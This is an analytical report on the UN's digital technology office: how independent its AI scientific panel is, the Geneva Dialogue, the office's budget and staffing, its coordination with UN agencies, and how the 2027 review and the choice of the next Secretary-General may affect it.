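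At the launch, Guterres drew the policy conclusion that the experts could not, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In the United Nations press release, Gill described the realities in the report as "independently verified". That overstates the report's basis, because the experts reviewed other people's research, and one of their main complaints was that too little independent testing exists.

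### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside ITU's annual AI for Good summit. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, and the panel's report was the scientific starting point for the discussions.

ODET has less formal influence over the Dialogue than over the panel. Paragraph 10 covers support for both bodies, but the president of the General Assembly appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary of each meeting. Governments do not negotiate the summary line by line, so it binds no one. It will mainly be used in 2027, when the next co-chairs must take it into account in their consultations on common understandings.

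The panel and the Dialogue are also meant to influence each other. The experts have promised to consider the outcomes of the Geneva meeting and to take on new tasks from member states. Their next annual report is for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

### How independent is the panel?

The Scientific Panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. A full cycle takes six to seven years. Approval gives governments a stake in the findings, but Oweke reports that reaching it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

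Tucker and colleagues find it unclear whether governments can filter the AI panel's reports in the same way. Direct filtering looks unlikely, since the resolution has no approval step and the members had full discretion over the content. The lack of an approval step also suits a subject that changes quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, so even a yearly report may be two or three doublings behind. But governments have not agreed to any of the findings, so those that dislike them can more easily ignore them.

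Independence from companies is less secure. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms, a tenth of the panel. The resolution permits this, and there is a case for it because outsiders know too little about the most advanced models. United Nations University (2025) advised such scientific bodies to use private-sector knowledge while avoiding conflicts of interest. Doing both requires clear procedures, which the panel lacked when it began. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution instead. When the Assembly appointed the members, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

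Five months later, Tucker and colleagues found no such explanation in the preliminary report, and no declarations of members' interests. The panel named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but gave no amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They asked for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientific work and ODET, which has its own policy aims. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel. Omidyar Network has also funded Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism.

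A more serious accusation followed on 25 September 2026. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) presented a Byline Times investigation alleging that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts", but that does not amount to admitting that they changed a finding. The UN maintains that disclosure and members serving in a personal capacity help to keep the panel impartial, and every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Outsiders cannot check how well these safeguards work while the disclosures stay private.

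The panel's independence from the UN itself has attracted less attention. In their report, the members start from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum" on cross-border risks of this scale. They call a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggest that the AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. These views may be sensible, but they are judgements about institutions more than findings about AI, and ODET has an interest in all of them. They don't show that ODET influenced the text. A public record of how the members drafted it, which Tucker and colleagues also want, would make it much easier to judge whether ODET did.

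## What can the office do with its staff, money and authority?

ODET began in 2025 with six permanent posts and $1.6 million from the UN's regular budget. An office of that size can organise meetings, write reports and look for donors, but it cannot pay for AI training or computing power in developing countries. It also has no authority over the much larger UN bodies whose work it has to coordinate.

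### Living on donations

The Envoy's office received $5,271,782 in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, according to the United Nations budget committee's December 2024 report. That is about $1.35 million a year. The European Union gave $1.79 million and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave $1.5 million, together about 62% of the total. Other donors, including Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the Gates Foundation and UNICEF, gave smaller sums.

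At the end of November 2024 the office had 11 positions, two of them vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior professional officers from Germany, Italy and South Korea. Officers' home governments usually pay for these posts under a UN scheme. Only two officials ranked between Gill and the junior staff.

Losing either main donor would have cost the office more than a quarter of its income. Moving the core posts to the regular budget reduced that risk, but it also made ODET compete with the rest of the Secretariat for money.

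### What member states approved

Guterres asked for $2,691,700 and 16 posts for 2025. Six of the posts would move from donor funding and ten would be new. The plan included a policy and research section, mostly in New York, and a three-person unit in Geneva to coordinate UN bodies. The cost would have risen to $3,436,900 in 2026, because the UN budgets for new posts in their first year as if they were vacant half the time.

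The budget advisory committee advised against all ten new posts. Its members wanted a better justification for the policy section and thought the six existing posts were enough to start with. They also recommended cutting the money for consultants and travel by 10%. The advice particularly affected coordination, because it left only the team leader's post in the Geneva unit, whose other two posts were new.

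Member states debated the advice in the Fifth Committee, the General Assembly's budget committee. The British delegate was disappointed by the proposed cuts, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* (2024). The US delegate called the Pact and the Compact "very significant agreements", a position the next administration reversed. Member states nevertheless followed the advice on ODET, as CADE notes. For the Pact as a whole, they approved $2.9 million of the $8.5 million that Guterres wanted, according to the sustainable-development institute IISD. They also created seven new posts, none of them in ODET.

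Guterres tried again in May 2025, asking for three more posts for ODET in 2026. The UN was by then short of cash, and he had launched UN80, a reform and cost-cutting programme, in March. In September he submitted a reduced request, the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

| Stage | Regular-budget posts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Request for 2025 | 16 | $2,691,700 |
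| Approved for 2025 | 6 | $1,623,200 |
| First request for 2026 | 9 | $1,898,500 |
| Reduced request for 2026 | 8 | $1,611,800 |

ODET did fairly well in the September proposal. Guterres wanted to cut the UN's regular budget by 15.1% from its 2025 level, but ODET's by only 0.7%, and the office would still have gained two posts. To offset their cost, he proposed to cut its travel budget by 71% and spend nothing on consultants. ODET also fared better than the office Guterres had planned for a special envoy for future generations, which was also part of the Pact's follow-up. The budget advisory committee did not support the envoy's post, and Guterres dropped the request.

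Member states decided against a new junior programme officer that Guterres had proposed for ODET, according to the draft resolution that emerged from their talks on 28 December 2025, the United Nations' *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). If they accepted the rest of his September proposal, the office has seven regular-budget posts in 2026. IISD reports that the UN-wide budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, with about 15% less money and 19% fewer posts than in 2025.

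The United Nations' *List of documents relating to the proposed programme plan and budget* places ODET's 2027 request under section 1 of the proposed budget, which covers overall policymaking and coordination. Member states settled the last two budgets in the final days of December, so they will probably settle the 2027 budget then too.

Even in its first year, ODET received about 0.04% of the regular budget. In 2025, the UN Youth Office, which is also new, had 16 posts and $4.0 million, more than twice as much money as ODET.

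The UN also cannot always spend what member states approve, because some of them pay late or not at all. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) reports that the UN began 2025 with $760 million in unpaid contributions and a cash deficit of $135 million. By March, managers were trying to hold back about $600 million, or 17% of the budget, by restricting spending and hiring. If ODET had held back the same percentage, it would have had about $276,000 less to spend.

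Member states have secured the core of the office, but its work on AI still depends on donors. The Scientific Panel's staff list includes nine ODET people, while Guterres requested only eight regular-budget posts for the whole office in 2026, so at least some of the nine must be paid from other sources or be on loan. In December 2024, Secretariat officials said that they did not assume existing donor agreements would continue and that ODET would draw up a new fundraising strategy.

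### Coordination without command

Secretariat officials told the budget advisory committee that a dozen bodies already worked on digital cooperation, including the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. ODET's "horizontal facilitation" does not change their mandates.

ODET can ask UN bodies what they are planning, compare their answers and bring together the ones whose plans overlap. If they cannot agree, Gill can take the problem to the Secretary-General, who can raise it with the heads of the agencies but cannot overrule them.

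Gill met regularly with the managing director of the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, a UN body that helps the poorest countries to acquire and use technology, and they agreed to cooperate more closely. Between 2025 and 2027 they intended to look for technologies that could be transferred to these countries, study what makes innovation succeed there, and use AI to speed up scientific research. The bank would contribute its assessments of each country's needs, and a pooled UN fund for digital cooperation could help to pay for the work.

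This was an easy case for coordination, because the bank had knowledge that ODET lacked and little reason to see it as a rival. Coordination is harder where UN agencies compete for mandates and donations, as Oweke says they do.

ODET also has too little money to win other bodies' cooperation by funding them. In 2025 UNCTAD had $90 million from the regular budget, and the UN's economic and social department had $107 million. Those sums cover far more than digital work, but ODET could add little to them. Some of the Compact's follow-up also went to other bodies. Guterres asked for $396,700 for UNCTAD in 2025 to support the working group on data governance, including travel for members from developing countries.

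The charge of duplication is reasonable. Besides its coordinating groups on the information society and on AI, the UN already had a task team on science and technology with 47 member entities, set up in 2015. Officials replied that none of these groups had a broad enough mandate. That was true, but to be expected, since the Compact was less than three months old. Member states could have widened an existing group's mandate instead of creating an office.

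The officials' argument is weakest on AI, because the Inter-Agency Working Group's draft terms of reference already aimed to support "current and future system-wide efforts" in that area, combining the UN's ethical and technical expertise. A better argument for ODET is that it has permanent staff who answer to the Secretary-General and can spend their time on coordination, while ITU and UNESCO support the working group with voluntary money. But that advantage was small in 2025, when ODET's coordination unit had a single post.

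Where ODET puts its staff also affects whom it can help. Officials wanted a stronger presence in Geneva because many of the agencies are there. Some governments asked for a presence in the global South, but ODET's third location is in Spain. Staff in Addis Ababa or Santiago, where two of the UN's regional commissions are based, would be closer to the governments that ODET most wants to help.

### Practical work on AI

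Most of ODET's practical work on AI so far consists of launches, agreements and reports. The AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia dates from May 2026. A report on AI systems as digital public goods followed in June, and a joint effort with the African Telecommunications Union in July.

This is sensible work for a small office, because partners can supply the trainers and the money. But a launch shows only that the partners agreed to start. Better evidence would be the number of officials who finished a course and used what they learned, or the number of overlapping projects that agencies merged. If, as Gill argues, such work is valuable because countries learn from each other, the best test is whether a government changed a policy, budget or contract because of what it learned from another.

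The limits are clearest in the work on finance. ODET can produce a report like the Secretary-General's on voluntary financing (A/79/966) with a few people, but filling a fund is much harder. The Advisory Body's lowest estimate of the need, $350 million a year, is more than 200 times ODET's regular budget for 2025.

ODET can help design the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has announced and approach donors for it, but the money has to come from governments, companies and foundations. ODET's staff also raise money for the Scientific Panel, so they may ask the same donors to fund both. A contribution to the fund would be a more concrete result than its launch, and training or computing power that reached a developing country would be more concrete still.

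### The 2027 review

Governments will hold a high-level review of the Compact in 2027 and a review of the whole Pact in 2028. ODET has no expiry date, but much of its work is less secure because the futures of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are also up for discussion in 2027.

The Compact review's effect on ODET will depend on how widely governments define it. If they only check progress on existing commitments, ODET will supply much of the evidence, because it tracks those commitments. Since it also has a stake in the process, governments would need other sources as well. If they also reconsider who does what on digital policy within the UN, they could give ODET more staff, narrow its role or hand some of its tasks to the agencies. A wider review would be riskier for the office but a better occasion to settle the argument about duplication.

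The pressure on the budget points towards a smaller or merged office. In the December 2025 draft, member states asked the Secretary-General to:

- look for synergies among the bodies in section 1 of the budget, which include ODET;
- add new duties to existing senior posts where possible, with one official holding two jobs;
- propose a marked reduction in the number of senior posts, or in their rank, in the budget for 2028.

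An office of about seven permanent posts led by an under-secretary-general is an obvious candidate for all of this, but the draft contains no plan to merge or move ODET, and the proposals of September 2025 left it where it was. Member states also find it easier to call for fewer senior posts in general than to give up a particular one. In the same draft, for example, they decided to keep the post of chief data protection and privacy officer, who heads an even smaller office.

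### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and his successor should take over the next day, but no one had been chosen by 4 December. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate before the General Assembly can appoint one, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the recommendation.

The Council's tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, also failed to produce a winner, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads UNCTAD, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four were from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including only one permanent member. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said most diplomats were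 concentrating on these two, though a late bid by someone new was possible.

AI has had a small place in the public campaign. In August the Ugandan candidate, Olara Otunnu, promised to harness AI's "unprecedented opportunities", and Ivonne A-Baki of Ecuador spoke of safeguarding human dignity in the age of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). It is hard to tell from either remark what the candidate would do with ODET. Grynspan's present job may be a better clue, since UNCTAD is one of the bodies that ODET tries to coordinate. A Secretary-General from UNCTAD would know the problem of overlapping mandates well, but might favour a different solution from Gill's.

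The new Secretary-General will have less freedom with ODET than Guterres had with the Envoy's office, which existed by his decision alone. He or she could replace Gill, assign the job to someone who already has another senior post, or give ODET less attention. Closing ODET or merging it with another office would need the agreement of member states, who created it and pay for its core staff.

The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree on a new Secretary-General (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*). Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could serve as caretaker. A caretaker would probably avoid big changes, which might protect ODET for a while. But ODET has few ways to influence the agencies other than its access to the Secretary-General, and that access would be worth less under a caretaker.
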